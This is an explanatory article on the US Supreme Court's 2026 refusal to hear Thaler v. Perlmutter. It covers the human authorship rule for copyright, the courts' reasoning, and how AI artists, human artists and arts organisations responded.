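# How AI artists, human artists and businesses responded when the US Supreme Court refused the Thaler copyright case in 2026

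## What did the Supreme Court refuse to hear, and what rule was left in place?

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* was a lawsuit over whether a picture with no human author can have copyright in the United States. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist from Missouri, sued Shira Perlmutter as Register of Copyrights, the head of the US Copyright Office, after the Office refused to register an image that he said his artificial intelligence (AI) system had made by itself. He lost in a federal trial court in 2023 and again in 2025 at the federal appeal court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the D.C. Circuit's ruling, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), in place. Under its human authorship requirement, US copyright exists only in what a human created. A purely AI-generated image, meaning one whose expressive content all came from an AI system,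 has none.

Copyright is a bundle of exclusive rights in an original work, chiefly the right to copy it and to make new works from it. Under the Copyright Act of 1976, those rights go first to the work's author, a term Congress did not define, and usually last for the author's life plus 70 years. They arise without an application, as soon as the author fixes the work in some lasting form, such as on canvas or a hard disk. Registration is the Copyright Office's recording of a claim. The government's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) explains that the owner of a US work generally cannot sue a copier in federal court until the Office has registered the work or refused to. Some money awards also depend on registering before the copying begins.

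Material that no copyright covers is in the public domain, where anyone may copy, change or sell it. The dispute was therefore about whether copyright existed at all, as well as whether the Office would register it. If the Office is right to refuse a picture because it has no author, the refusal takes no rights from the applicant, because the picture was in the public domain from the day it appeared.

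### The application and the refusals

Thaler applied to register the picture *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* on 3 November 2018. (The Copyright Office's final decision and Thaler's own later petition both give this date, but the appeal court's opinion gives 19 May 2019.) *Supreme Court Declines Case About Copyrights for Material Created by AI* (Vadum, 2026) describes the picture as showing train tracks entering a portal among what look like purple and green plants. Thaler named the "Creativity Machine" as the author and himself as the claimant, on the ground that he owned the machine. *No Copyright in AI-Created Works, Says Copyright Office*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reprints much of the Office's final decision and includes the note Thaler attached to his application. In it he told the Office that an algorithm had created the work autonomously, and that he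 wanted to register it as a work made for hire, the category in which an employer owns what an employee makes.

The copyright application, both court opinions and the petition to the Supreme Court all use the name "Creativity Machine" for Thaler's system. Some accounts, including Schneider's *The Final Word?* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Supreme Court Denies Petition on Copyright Authorship by AI*, instead use DABUS, the name of the system that Thaler listed as the inventor on patent applications in a parallel campaign that he also lost. The rulings don't depend on whether the two names refer to the same system.

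The Office first refused to register the picture on 12 August 2019, because no human being had created it. Thaler asked it to reconsider, and it refused again in March 2020. He asked once more, and the Office's Review Board issued the final refusal on 14 February 2022. In both requests, he agreed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship" but argued that requiring it was unconstitutional and unsupported by statute or case law.

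The Board knew of no US court that had considered whether AI could be an author in copyright law, so it relied mainly on cases about other non-humans. A federal appeals court had held that a monkey could not sue over photographs it had taken of itself. The same court had found copyright in a book whose words supposedly came from celestial beings, but only because people had selected and arranged the revelations. A different appeals court had refused copyright in a living garden because it owed most of its form to nature. The Board also cited a patent case of Thaler's, in which a federal court in Virginia held in 2021 that an inventor must be a natural person. It rejected the work-made-for-hire argument because that category depends on a contract, and the Creativity Machine could not enter into one.

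### How the courts reasoned

Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington upheld the refusal on 18 August 2023. Her opinion, which Thaler's lawyer, Abbott, reprinted as an appendix to *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, relies on history, especially an 1884 Supreme Court case about a portrait photograph of Oscar Wilde. The defendants had argued that a photograph is the product of a machine. The Court upheld the copyright because the photographer had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light, giving form to his own idea. Howell reasoned that copyright could cover work made with any new tool, but had never covered work made "absent any guiding human hand". Thaler offered several theories about how the machine's copyright might have passed to him, but she rejected them because there was no copyright to pass.

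The D.C. Circuit affirmed on 18 March 2025 (130 F.4th 1039). Judge Patricia Millett, writing for a three-judge panel, used narrower reasoning than Howell and relied almost entirely on the Copyright Act. She replaced "author" with "machine" wherever it appears in the Act and checked whether the provisions still made sense.

The Copyright Act's provisions on authors mostly do not fit a machine. Copyright belongs at first to the author, so an author must be able to own property, which a machine cannot do. The term of protection usually depends on the author's life. For work made for hire, it is 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first, which Millett took to be roughly a human lifespan. When an author dies, a widow, widower, child or grandchild inherits the right to cancel old transfers of the copyright. A transfer needs the owner's signature. Joint authors must intend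 to merge their contributions, and the court observed that machines do not have intentions. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools that people own and repair.

Several of these clues are weak on their own, since people without children can also be authors, for example. Millett conceded this and gave a better counterexample than Thaler had. Married American women in the nineteenth century were legally authors even though they could not own the copyrights. She claimed only that the Act as a whole fits human authors and no others.

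Millett also argued from timing. The Copyright Office had raised the question of computer authorship in 1966 and had written a human-origin rule into its manual in 1973. The court inferred that when Congress used the word "author" again in 1976, it adopted the Office's meaning. Millett also cited a commission that Congress had set up to study new technology, which compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter, an inert instrument that does only what a person directs it to do. This is now the most dated part of the opinion, because the commission reported in 1978, after the Act had passed, and its description hardly fits an image generator whose results regularly surprise the person using it. But the court had to decide what Congress meant in 1976, and an outdated picture of computers is still good evidence of that.

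Thaler's best textual argument relied on the work-made-for-hire provision. Corporations have counted as authors under it for more than a century, which he took to show that authors need not be human, and he argued that the Creativity Machine was in effect his employee. Millett answered that under the Act an employer "is considered" the author, which is different from being the author. On her reading, the provision transfers a human creator's copyright, instantly and by operation of law, to whoever hired that person, so without a human creator there is no copyright to transfer. Abbott objected that companies register such works without disclosing whether any natural person took part. He described the registrations fairly, but the lack of disclosure does not show that no person was involved.

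The court did not decide whether the Constitution, as well as the Act, requires a human author, or whether Thaler himself was the author because he had built and used the machine. He had never argued to the Copyright Office that he was the author. He first raised that argument before Howell, telling her that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI". She refused to consider it because a court reviewing an agency's decision works from the facts the agency had. His opening brief on appeal addressed her refusal in one sentence, which the judges held was too little to preserve the argument.

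This history also explains a common error about the case. In many reports, Thaler prompted the system, meaning he gave it an instruction like those users type into an image generator. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case* describes him as having provided prompts and left the result unedited. But he told the Copyright Office that the machine had generated the picture autonomously. His own filings are inconsistent, since his petition to the Supreme Court again calls him the user and programmer who "directed the AI to make the Work". Legally, only what he told the Copyright Office matters. The courts decided a case in which, by his own account, no person had contributed anything creative. The judges never considered prompting, so the case is not a ruling on it.

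Millett made clear that the human-authorship requirement does not bar copyright in work made with AI, so long as the author is a human being, "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". Read literally, that wording seems to allow even the person who built an AI system to count as the author. But the remark was an aside, and she called disputes about how much a human must contribute "neither here nor there" in Thaler's case. Her court also did not rule on the Copyright Office's tests for works that combine a person's expression with AI output.

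### The petition and the government's answer

In May 2025 the D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case, and no judge of the full court asked for a vote on it. On 9 October 2025 Abbott petitioned the Supreme Court for certiorari, asking it to hear an appeal on whether AI output can have copyright "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". He argued that the case was suitable for review because no facts were disputed, and warned that a later ruling would come too late for an industry already taking shape around the Copyright Office's rule.

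The petition's strongest argument is its comparison with photography. Courts do not ask photographers to prove that they controlled the result, and even a lucky snapshot has copyright. Abbott argued that if Thaler spent all day taking photographs at random, he would be the author of every one, yet he gets nothing when he lets an AI system run all day. The government replied that nobody in the photography cases had listed the camera as the sole author. That reply is decisive here because the comparison supports treating the person behind the machine as an author, and Thaler had given up that argument. The comparison would help someone who still claimed to be the author much more.

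Abbott also relied on accession, the old property rule under which the owner of a cow owns her calf, and cited a sixth-century Irish king who had applied it to books. By the same logic, the owner of an AI system would own whatever it produces. Sauer and colleagues answered that owning the Creativity Machine might well make Thaler the owner of any physical prints it produced, but that the Act separates ownership of an object from copyright in the work it carries. Buying a painting, for example, does not by itself give the buyer the right to sell posters of it.

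The government mostly tried to make the case look narrow. Abbott had asked about AI output in general, but the government rewrote the question to cover an image "for which no human author had been identified". *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case* (Crouch, 2026) called this a strategic reframing, and noted that the brief kept to the wording of the statute and avoided the arguments about innovation and incentives that are common in public debate. The government added that no appeal court had ever decided the other way, and disagreement between appeal courts is the most common reason for the justices to take a case. The Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material between March 2023 and January 2025, so people who used AI were not shut out. In 2023 the Court had already turned down Thaler's similar petition about AI inventors.

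IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* reports that outside groups on both sides asked the Court to hear the case. A group of professors asked it to rule for Thaler. Two conservative organisations, Phyllis Schlafly Eagles and the Eagle Forum's legal fund, asked it to rule against him, partly because they feared that copyright in large amounts of AI output would expose human creators to infringement claims. In his reply, Thaler said that policy in the United Kingdom and China favours protection for such works.

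### What the denial means

The Court denied the petition on 2 March 2026 in an unsigned order. The justices gave no reasons, and none recorded a dissent.

Four of the nine justices must vote to grant certiorari, so a denial means only that fewer than four wanted to hear this case at this time. The lower court's ruling stays in force, but the Supreme Court has not approved it or set a precedent. Morgan Lewis rightly told its clients in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) that the Court could still take up the human authorship requirement in a later case. The absence of a dissent is weak evidence that no justice wanted to hear the case, because justices who vote to hear a case often don't say so publicly.

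Some accounts read too much into the order. Nelson, in *SCOTUS Rejects Thaler's Appeal*, wrote that the refusal "makes clear" that AI-generated works cannot receive protection, but it was the D.C. Circuit that made this clear, a year earlier. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, correctly reported that the Court had acted without comment, but then concluded that it "agreed" with the government and the appeal court. The Court may have agreed, but nobody outside it knows. For the same reason, it is wrong to say that the Court "ruled" on AI art. Reuters' *US Supreme Court declines to hear dispute over copyrights for AI-generated material* (2026) accurately uses "declines" instead.

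The Court's request for a government response the previous autumn is better evidence that the justices were interested in AI authorship than the denial itself. The Court turns away nearly all petitions, and it denied this one without explanation, as usual. The docket on SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* page records that the government waived its right to respond on 28 October 2025, which is common when its lawyers think a petition has no prospects. The Court asked for a response anyway, as Sauer (2025) acknowledged in a letter requesting more time. Bishop (2026), a professor who offered a brief in support of neither side, took the Court's request as a sign that it wanted to know more.

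That is probably right but incomplete. By custom a single justice can prompt a request for the government's views, so at least one seems to have been curious. But the government's brief, filed on 23 January 2026, argued that the case raised only an odd and narrow question, and the Court denied the petition within six weeks. Perhaps some justices are interested in AI authorship but decided that Thaler's application was the wrong place to start. The sequence of events would also fit a passing curiosity that the brief satisfied.

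The D.C. Circuit's decision binds only the federal courts in Washington, but it has a wider effect in practice because the Copyright Office handles registration for the whole country and applies the same requirement to everyone. A court in New York or California could still disagree, though no appeals court has shown any sign of doing so. Anyone who tells the Office, as Thaler did, that a machine made a picture unaided can expect to be refused. Because Thaler described his picture that way, the courts did not decide whether someone who shapes a picture through prompts can copyright it. *Allen v. Perlmutter*, filed in Colorado in 2024, raises that question, since the plaintiff claims to have shaped his picture through prompts.

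## How did Thaler, his lawyers and people who make art with AI respond?

Thaler called the denial "a philosophical milestone rather than a defeat" in an email to the news site CNET, according to *A Long-Running AI Copyright Question Gets an Answer* (Gallaga, 2026), published two days after the order. He said that by "bringing DABUS into the legal system" he had confronted a question "long confined to theory": whether invention and creativity must stay tied to humans, or whether a machine working by itself can originate ideas. He was unsure whether he would take further legal action.

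Gallaga adds that Thaler is still certain that copyright law, as written, is meant to exclude nonhuman inventors. If Thaler said this, he conceded the point he had spent nearly four years contesting in court. But the article may be wrong, since his filings argue the opposite throughout.

DABUS is the name from Thaler's patent applications, so he seems to regard the patent and copyright cases as one campaign about what machines can do. He has described DABUS as sentient for years, and that belief explains why he named the machine as the author. An applicant who mainly wanted to sell prints would have named himself and described the software as his tool. Patently-O's *Human Authorship Requirement for AI-Generated Works* (2025) describes the lawsuit as a test case that Thaler and Abbott set up, meaning they brought it chiefly to make the courts answer a question.

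Thaler wanted recognition for the machine, but he also asked to own the copyright himself. The petition calls it "his rightful property". Nobody asked in any filing for the machine to own anything.

His lawyers also told a rather different story from the one he told CNET. Three weeks before the denial, *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Thaler, 2026) argued that he had only ever disclaimed "traditional" human authorship, and that he had made "non-traditional and indirect creative contributions" by building and using the system. That comes close to calling him a co-author. Once the case was over, he went back to talking about machines that originate ideas by themselves. The lawyers' version had a better chance in court, but he probably believes the other one.

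Abbott now has to wait for the appeal courts to disagree with one another, which he had argued against in the reply brief he signed. He pointed out that they could not have disagreed yet, because Thaler's was the first published refusal of a registration over the use of AI, and the first lawsuit against such a refusal.

A split between appeals courts could take a long time to emerge. Allen's lawsuit in Colorado may reach a different appeals court, but Allen says he is the author of his picture. A ruling in his favour need not contradict the D.C. Circuit, which left room for human authors who use AI. To create a split, someone would have to tell the Copyright Office, as Thaler did, that no person made the creative choices, and then win in another appeals court, but almost nobody who wants to protect a picture has a reason to say that.

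The Artificial Inventor Project, which Abbott leads, recorded the denial on its website in one neutral sentence. It also noted that Bishop had asked to file her brief on 8 March, six days after the Court refused the case.

### The groups that wanted the Court to take the case

The professors and the conservative organisations that urged the justices to hear the appeal had nearly opposite reasons. Yanisky-Ravid, Lessig and colleagues (2025) wrote *Brief of Amici Curiae* for a law school clinic and 14 professors, researchers and lawyers, all of whom wanted copyright for AI output. Lawrence Lessig's involvement is surprising because he made his reputation arguing against longer and stronger copyright.

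Much of their complaint was about uncertainty. The Copyright Office asks for "sufficient human authorship" and decides case by case, so an applicant can follow its guidance and still be refused. They went too far in saying that there appeared to be no US case of copyright in a work that used AI, even where a person had contributed substantially. The Office had already registered hundreds of such works, so the statement is defensible only if it refers to the AI-generated parts, which the Office excludes.

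Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues offered the justices several ways to grant protection and did not choose between them. The Court could treat the AI system as an employee whose work belongs to its user or owner. It could treat the user as the author, as it would a film director who shapes what others perform. Or it could accept the AI system as the author when the system does most of the creative work. These solutions can give the copyright to different people, which matters to anyone who uses a generator that a company owns.

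They also warned that creators and investors would leave for countries with more generous laws. The United Kingdom, Ireland, New Zealand, India, South Africa and Hong Kong all give copyright in computer-generated works to the person who made the necessary arrangements, so Thaler would have a reasonable claim there. China is a much weaker example because its law still requires a human author, and a picture that no person shaped would probably be denied copyright there too. A Beijing court recognised copyright in an AI image in November 2023 because it found that the person who wrote the prompts had made enough creative choices, and a court in Changshu reached a similar result in 2025. But a footnote in the same brief cites another Chinese decision that went against a user who had shown too little creative input.

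In his reply, Thaler said that the more generous laws abroad put American residents and businesses at a disadvantage, but it is hard to see how, since each country mostly applies its own copyright rules to foreigners and locals alike. A British artist has no US copyright in a purely AI-generated image either, and an American who sells one in Britain can generally rely on British law there. The American rule makes the US market less attractive to anyone selling such pictures, wherever they are from.

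Phyllis Schlafly Eagles and Eagle Forum Education & Legal Defense Fund's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) formally supports Thaler's petition and acknowledges good arguments on both sides, but most of what it says favours the human authorship requirement. (Lessig and Eagle Forum had been allies once. In 2002 Lessig argued before the Supreme Court against a longer copyright term, and Eagle Forum's legal fund filed a brief on his side.)

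The D.C. Circuit's reasoning troubled Phyllis Schlafly Eagles and Eagle Forum Education & Legal Defense Fund. Millett interpreted only the Copyright Act, which Congress can amend, and she wrote that if requiring a human author ever held back original work, that would be an argument for Congress to consider. The two organisations read this as an invitation to lobbyists. They wanted the justices to decide whether the Constitution requires a human author, as the Court had decided in 1991 that it requires originality. They also feared infringement claims, which could cost a human creator up to $150,000 a work for wilful copying.

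The denial was far from the worst possible outcome for supporters of copyright in AI output, because Congress can still try to change the rule by ordinary legislation. It could not have done so if the Court had taken the case and ruled that the Constitution requires a human author.

### Does the rule discourage people from making art with AI?

Abbott told the justices that the Copyright Office had created "a chilling effect on anyone else considering using AI creatively". He argued from the purpose of copyright, which the Supreme Court has repeatedly said is to get more works made and published for the public's benefit, with paying authors only the means. If AI output has no copyright, anyone can use it for free, so people lose the financial reason to make or release it. He warned that a later ruling would come too late to prevent this harm, because AI use in the creative industries would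 already have suffered during "critically important years".

The premise is sound, and Howell had not disputed it. She had answered that machines need no promise of exclusive rights to make them work. Abbott replied, in effect, that the people who build and run the machines do respond to money. He is right, but whether they need exclusive rights as an incentive is an empirical question.

Thaler's petition greatly exaggerates in saying that refusing copyright removes "any incentive whatsoever". People make pictures for pleasure, for a client who pays on delivery, or to illustrate a product that earns money in other ways. Companies that build image generators earn mostly from subscriptions and usage fees, which their customers pay whether or not the output has copyright. Copyright would make those subscriptions somewhat more valuable, but its effect on AI development may go no further than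 that.

The timing also weakens the argument that the rule discourages people from making AI pictures. The Copyright Office refused Thaler for the last time in February 2022, just before image generators became widely available, so nearly all of the boom in AI pictures has happened under the rule. Abbott told the Court that making AI-generated works had become "a mainstream activity" in the creative industry and among the American public. He meant to show that the case was urgent, but his claim also implies that many people make these works despite the rule. He predicted that most commercial works submitted for registration would soon rely at least partly on generative AI, which is hard to reconcile with the rule seriously discouraging its use.

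The professors' brief has the same difficulty, since it argues that AI is already everywhere and also that the rule is holding it back. Its figures are weak evidence for either claim when it comes to pictures:

- In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 78% of respondents said that their organisation used AI in at least one business function. That covers every kind of AI.
- Wondercraft, a company that sells AI audio tools, found that more than 80% of its users had brought AI into their creative work. One would expect that of people who use an AI audio tool.
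- Another survey found 89% of small US businesses using AI for tasks such as data analysis, marketing and public relations. Few of those tasks depend on owning a picture.

None of these figures measures how many images people made, or compares what they made with what they would have made if copyright had been available. Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues relied on a 2017 article about entrepreneurship in general for their claim that legal uncertainty drives people out of a market.

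The growth of AI image-making does not prove that copyright is unnecessary, because it might have grown faster with copyright. The millions of people who generate pictures for fun are also a poor guide to whether a small studio will spend a year on an AI-animated film. Copyright matters most for works that are expensive to make and cheap to copy, so any harm from its absence would show up there first. But AI lowers the cost of making things, as Abbott himself stressed, so fewer projects should need copyright to be worth starting.

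Studios or publishers could provide better evidence by naming projects that they dropped because they could not own the result. Researchers could also compare spending on AI-made work in China and the United States before and after the Beijing ruling, although so much else was changing in both countries that the comparison would be rough. Neither Abbott nor the professors offered such evidence, though the Copyright Office had already asked for it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) drew on more than 10,000 comments, from all 50 states and 67 countries, and concluded that nobody had made the case for extra protection of AI output. The Office was not neutral, because it was judging its own policy, but its request had given people with examples an obvious place to send them.

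Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues said that the rule discourages people from sharing work publicly if they used AI. It more likely discourages them from admitting that they used it. Thaler lost because he was open about the machine's role, while an applicant who keeps quiet may well get a registration, though at the risk of losing it later. If many people conceal their use of AI, the rule is distorting behaviour without reducing the amount of art. It would be hard to measure how many do, because those who succeed go undetected.

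The claim that the rule has stopped people from making art with AI looks wrong. The rule may have discouraged some expensive projects, but nobody who asked the Court to intervene identified one.

### What people who make art with AI want

Thaler is not typical of AI artists, and the best-known of them want something different from what he asked for. He cited two of them as evidence in his reply. Kris Kashtanova used the image generator Midjourney and "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts" to make the images in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*. Jason Allen, the plaintiff in the Colorado case, entered prompts and revisions at least 624 times to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Copyright Office refused copyright in Kashtanova's images in February 2023 and in Allen's picture that September.

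It is unclear whether either of them commented on the Supreme Court's denial, but in their own cases both claimed authorship for themselves, not for Midjourney. When he sued in 2024, Allen complained that other people were copying his picture and that he could do nothing about it. His complaint was about losing control and income, which is a more common grievance than Thaler's among people who sell pictures.

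In the reply brief, Thaler's lawyers present Kashtanova and Allen as fellow victims of the same policy, but a victory for Thaler might not have helped them much. Thaler owned, programmed and used his system, so the courts never had to separate those roles in his case, whereas Kashtanova and Allen were only users. If accession applied, as Thaler argued, copyright in their pictures would have gone first to the company behind Midjourney, and they would have had to rely on its terms of service to get it. The employee theory raises a similar problem, because the courts would have to decide whether the system works for the company or for the customer. A British-style rule, which favours the person who made the arrangements, would probably suit them better, although the company and the customer could each claim to have made some of the arrangements.

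Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues also made a special plea for disabled artists, citing Sean Aaberg, an illustrator of the board game *Dungeon Degenerates*, who continued his career with generative AI after a stroke. Someone who can no longer hold a pen may be able to make pictures by speaking a prompt aloud. Yanisky-Ravid, Chen and colleagues had earlier backed Thaler at the D.C. Circuit in *Brief of Legal Professors*, joined by Elisa Shupe, a disabled veteran. The concern is serious, but an artist in Aaberg's position presumably has an idea of the picture and works towards it, and so needs the law to count that direction as authorship, which Thaler's application did not ask for.

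Futurism's *Slop Protection*, an article openly hostile to AI art, mentions users of AI image generators who complain that others are plagiarising their prompts. Critics enjoy the irony, since the generators learned to make pictures from other people's work. The complaints illustrate that people who rely on prompts can feel as possessive about their work as any other artist, though they don't show how many do.

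Hardly anyone besides Thaler seems to want a machine recognized as an author for its own sake. The professors included the idea as a fallback, citing investment and the supply of new works. They saw naming a machine as author as a legal way to give a person or company the copyright.

The companies that make AI art tools took no public part in the case at this stage, and none signed either supporting brief. They may have seen little to gain, since their products sell well without copyright in the output, and a rule that gave the system's owner the copyright in customers' pictures would have caused trouble with those customers. Or their lawyers may have judged, as the government did, that Thaler's application was too unusual to be worth contesting. Companies often wait until the Supreme Court has agreed to hear a case before filing, so their absence is only weak evidence of indifference.

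People who are content to make AI pictures without copyright are the hardest group to hear from, because the court's order changed nothing for them and they had no reason to comment. There are probably a great many of them. Someone who generates a birthday card or a portrait for a role-playing game loses nothing if a stranger copies it, and has little use for a copyright registration. Some may never have heard of the rule, so their silence doesn't show that they approve of it.

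## How did human artists and their organisations respond?

Most of the artists and arts writers who commented on the denial welcomed it. Artists' organisations said much less, probably because they were busy with a different dispute, over whether AI companies may train their systems on artists' work without permission or payment. Thaler's case had nothing to do with training, but some of those who celebrated the denial wrote as if it had.

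### Why artists were pleased

The New York cartoonist Jason Chatfield (2026), in *The Supreme Court Just Made AI Art Legally Worthless*, wrote that he felt "a deep, warm wave of schadenfreude" at the news. He had spent two hours that morning struggling with a pen nib to draw someone falling into a toilet, a picture he thought an image generator could have made in four seconds. He seems to have been pleased partly because the law favoured the person who did the work.

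Many artists will share the feeling, but US copyright does not depend on effort. A cartoon drawn in ten seconds has the same protection as one drawn in two hours, and spending hours generating versions of an AI image does not by itself make the image protectable.

Chatfield also brought up the 1884 case about the photograph of Oscar Wilde. He wrote that "tech bros" compare typing a prompt to clicking a shutter, and that the courts have firmly rejected the comparison. The Copyright Office has taken a similar position, but the courts in Thaler's case never considered prompting. As for "legally worthless", people can still sell a picture that has no copyright.

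The A.V. Club's *Supreme Court blocks another bid to copyright AI art* said the justices had "struck a win for artists" by refusing to do anything, and the British comics site downthetubes repeated the line in *AI-generated art can't be copyrighted*. The A.V. Club's writer, Matt Schimkowitz, gave little reason beyond the many copyright violations related to AI. Futurism made the same connection when it paired the "crushing blow" to AI artists with the complaint that image generators were trained on other people's pictures. This is a strange reason to celebrate, because denying copyright to the output pays nothing to the artists whose work trained the system. And if a generator reproduces an artist's character, the artist can sue whether or not the new picture is copyrighted.

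Some artists saw the refusal as a selling point for human-made work. The Human-Made Art Society's *The Law Just Took a Stand for Human-Made Art*, a post in an online community for artists, told members: "AI art can't be owned. Human art can." It predicted that collectors would see a widening gap between the two. One member called the post misleading because the Supreme Court had not ruled on anything. The poster replied that several lawyers had already advised that nobody could copyright an AI-generated logo or image. Both had a point, since the Court had made no ruling but applicants still face the Copyright Office's rule. Another member asked whether artists could now freely use the work of Ai-Da, a robot that makes art. That would depend on how much the people around the robot contribute to its pictures.

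The denial gave human artists no new rights, because copyright already covered their drawings and not AI output. It publicised that difference, which may help someone selling prints at a fair, and removed the immediate risk that the justices would abolish it.

Photographers' publications were more restrained. PetaPixel's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Image Copyright Case* reported the order without comment. Gavilan, in *US Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Copyright Case*, told readers of DIY Photography that they might still have copyright in parts of an AI-assisted picture if they made significant creative decisions. By 8 April Schonauer (2026), in *The Supreme Court Buried An Easy AI Case*, was warning readers of Pro Photo Daily that harder cases were coming. Many photographers use AI tools for editing, so they have an interest on both sides of the issue. They also have reason to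 be wary of the claim that a machine made the picture, since the defendants in the Oscar Wilde case used that claim against a photographer.

### Doctorow's argument that the rule helps artists

Cory Doctorow, a novelist who has campaigned for years against strengthening copyright, gave the most detailed reasons for celebrating the refusal. He published *Supreme Court saves artists from AI* on his blog, Pluralistic, on 3 March 2026, the day after the order.

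Doctorow says copyright requires a human being to do something creative that leaves a physical record. A monkey that takes a photograph is not human, and a company that spends a fortune compiling a telephone directory has not done anything creative, so neither the photograph nor the directory has copyright. An AI image leaves a record on a disk, and he accepts that the prompt may be creative enough to have copyright itself, as an art director's notes might. But the picture that comes back from the generator has no copyright, because no human author made it.

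Doctorow thinks the rule is "wonderful news for creative workers". A studio or publisher needs copyright to stop other people from selling its products, and to get copyright it must pay people to do creative work. He expects companies to try to save money by generating a script or an image and paying someone a little to polish it. Under the Copyright Office's policy, though, the company would own the copyright only in that person's changes, perhaps "a few pixels or vectors rearranged", and anyone could take the rest. He thinks employers will pay artists because they hate being copied even more than they hate paying them.

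He then argues that employers cannot use their bargaining power to escape the rule that AI output is in the public domain. A powerful company can insist that an artist sign away a right, but public-domain status is a legal fact about the output, not a right that the artist holds and could give up in a contract.

The first step is sound, except that Doctorow says the Supreme Court "cemented" the rule. An order without reasons cannot do that. He is more persuasive when he says that Thaler did human artists a favour by pursuing such a weak case. If Thaler had not persisted, there would have been no appeal court ruling for the justices to leave in place.

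Doctorow's claim about employers is a prediction, and it depends on how much a company values copyright in a particular product and how many people it needs to get it. Copyright depends on the amount of human expression in a work rather than the number of people involved, though Doctorow writes that a work becomes more copyrightable as more humans take part. One illustrator can supply a great deal of expression, so a studio could dismiss nine artists out of ten and still own everything the tenth draws. The essay offers no evidence on whether companies have kept artists on because of the rule.

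The distinction between a fact and a right is mostly correct, because no clause in an illustrator's contract can create copyright in a purely AI-generated image. But Congress could change the Copyright Act, and Doctorow himself says that copyright is "just a law". If the companies he distrusts persuaded Congress to change it, all artists could lose the rule at once, even if none of them had agreed to give it up.

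The rule also spares human artists the mass infringement claims that the conservative organisations had warned the Supreme Court about, though hardly any artists mentioned this benefit. An accidental resemblance is not infringement, but proving that it was accidental costs money. IPWatchdog reported that the same organisations also argued that fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission, rests on an author's implied consent, which an AI system cannot give. On that view, an artist who parodied an AI image might have no defence. This argument is doubtful, and less realistic than the worry about mass claims, because consent is not among the factors that the Copyright Act lists for deciding fair use.

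### What the organisations had already said

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners from individual artists to large media companies, does not mention Thaler in its round-up *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from March 2026* (2026). The round-up covers many other stories, including piracy of sports broadcasts and a small publisher's dispute over sending free copies to the Library of Congress. March was a busy month, with a Supreme Court decision on internet providers' liability for piracy that the alliance called "clearly erroneous", but the alliance would surely have included Thaler if it thought the denial had changed anything for its members.

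The alliance focused much more on AI training. It counted almost 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies, at least ten filed that March. In comments from October 2025, the Copyright Alliance (2025) said that its members had embraced a free market in licences for AI training, and that undermining such licences would reduce people's incentives to create.

After the Copyright Office's report of January 2025, the Authors Guild, which represents writers, argued in *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of AI Report* that AI output should have neither copyright nor any new form of protection designed for it. The Guild had compared repeated prompting to spinning a roulette wheel until the right number comes up, and the Office adopted the comparison. The Guild also admitted that nobody can reliably tell which sentences in a text came from an AI system, and that authors may forget or die without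 leaving records. This difficulty weakens Doctorow's argument, because an employer that conceals its use of AI loses nothing unless someone finds out.

Authors Alliance, which often disagrees with the Guild about copyright, called the D.C. Circuit's ruling "a sensible result" in March 2025. The two organisations seem to agree that a machine should not be an author.

In June 2023 the Graphic Artists Guild, which represents illustrators and designers, asked the Copyright Office to keep protecting only the human-made elements of AI works (Graphic Artists Guild, 2023). It also wanted image generators' terms of use to leave AI artists the copyright in the pictures they upload and in their complex prompts. When Howell ruled against Thaler two months later, the guild reported her decision in *Judge Rules AI Artwork Can’t Be Copyrighted*. It said the artists most affected by AI faced critical questions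 about how much human authorship copyright requires and how copyright can continue to encourage creators.

It is unclear whether the Concept Art Association, which represents artists who design films and games, or the main photographers' associations commented on the denial. It is also unclear whether the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the other artists suing the image-generator company Stability AI did. Their lawsuit is about AI training, and in *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026), Cleary Gottlieb expected the case to reach potentially decisive motions in 2026. A ruling in that lawsuit could affect the artists' income far more directly than Thaler's case.

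### The dispute over training

Developers build an image generator by copying a huge number of existing pictures and using them to adjust a model until it can produce new ones. Many artists regard this copying as the main injury. Their portfolios helped to build a product that now competes with them for commissions, and nobody asked or paid them. The rule in Thaler's case decides only whether anyone owns the images a generator produces. Critical Playground's *The Supreme Court Just Clarified One Thing About AI Art* noted that the ruling left open whether AI companies may legally train on copyrighted art.

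The Graphic Artists Guild says that training without permission is infringement. Doctorow says that copyright law "clearly permits" it, because the developer makes temporary copies, analyses them mathematically and publishes a model containing facts about them. Both are too confident. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025* describes three rulings from that year:

- In June, a federal judge in California held that the AI company Anthropic had made fair use of books by training a language model on them, but left it facing damages for downloading pirated copies.
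- Two days later, another California judge ruled for Meta in a similar case. That judge stressed that the authors' lawyers had produced too little evidence, and discussed at length how AI output could damage the market for human work.
- Earlier in the year, a court had ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used a competitor's legal research material to train its own product. The product was not generative AI, and Ross appealed.

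None of these cases was about pictures. The alliance says the Anthropic decision has many flaws, but it praises the Meta judge's discussion of market harm.

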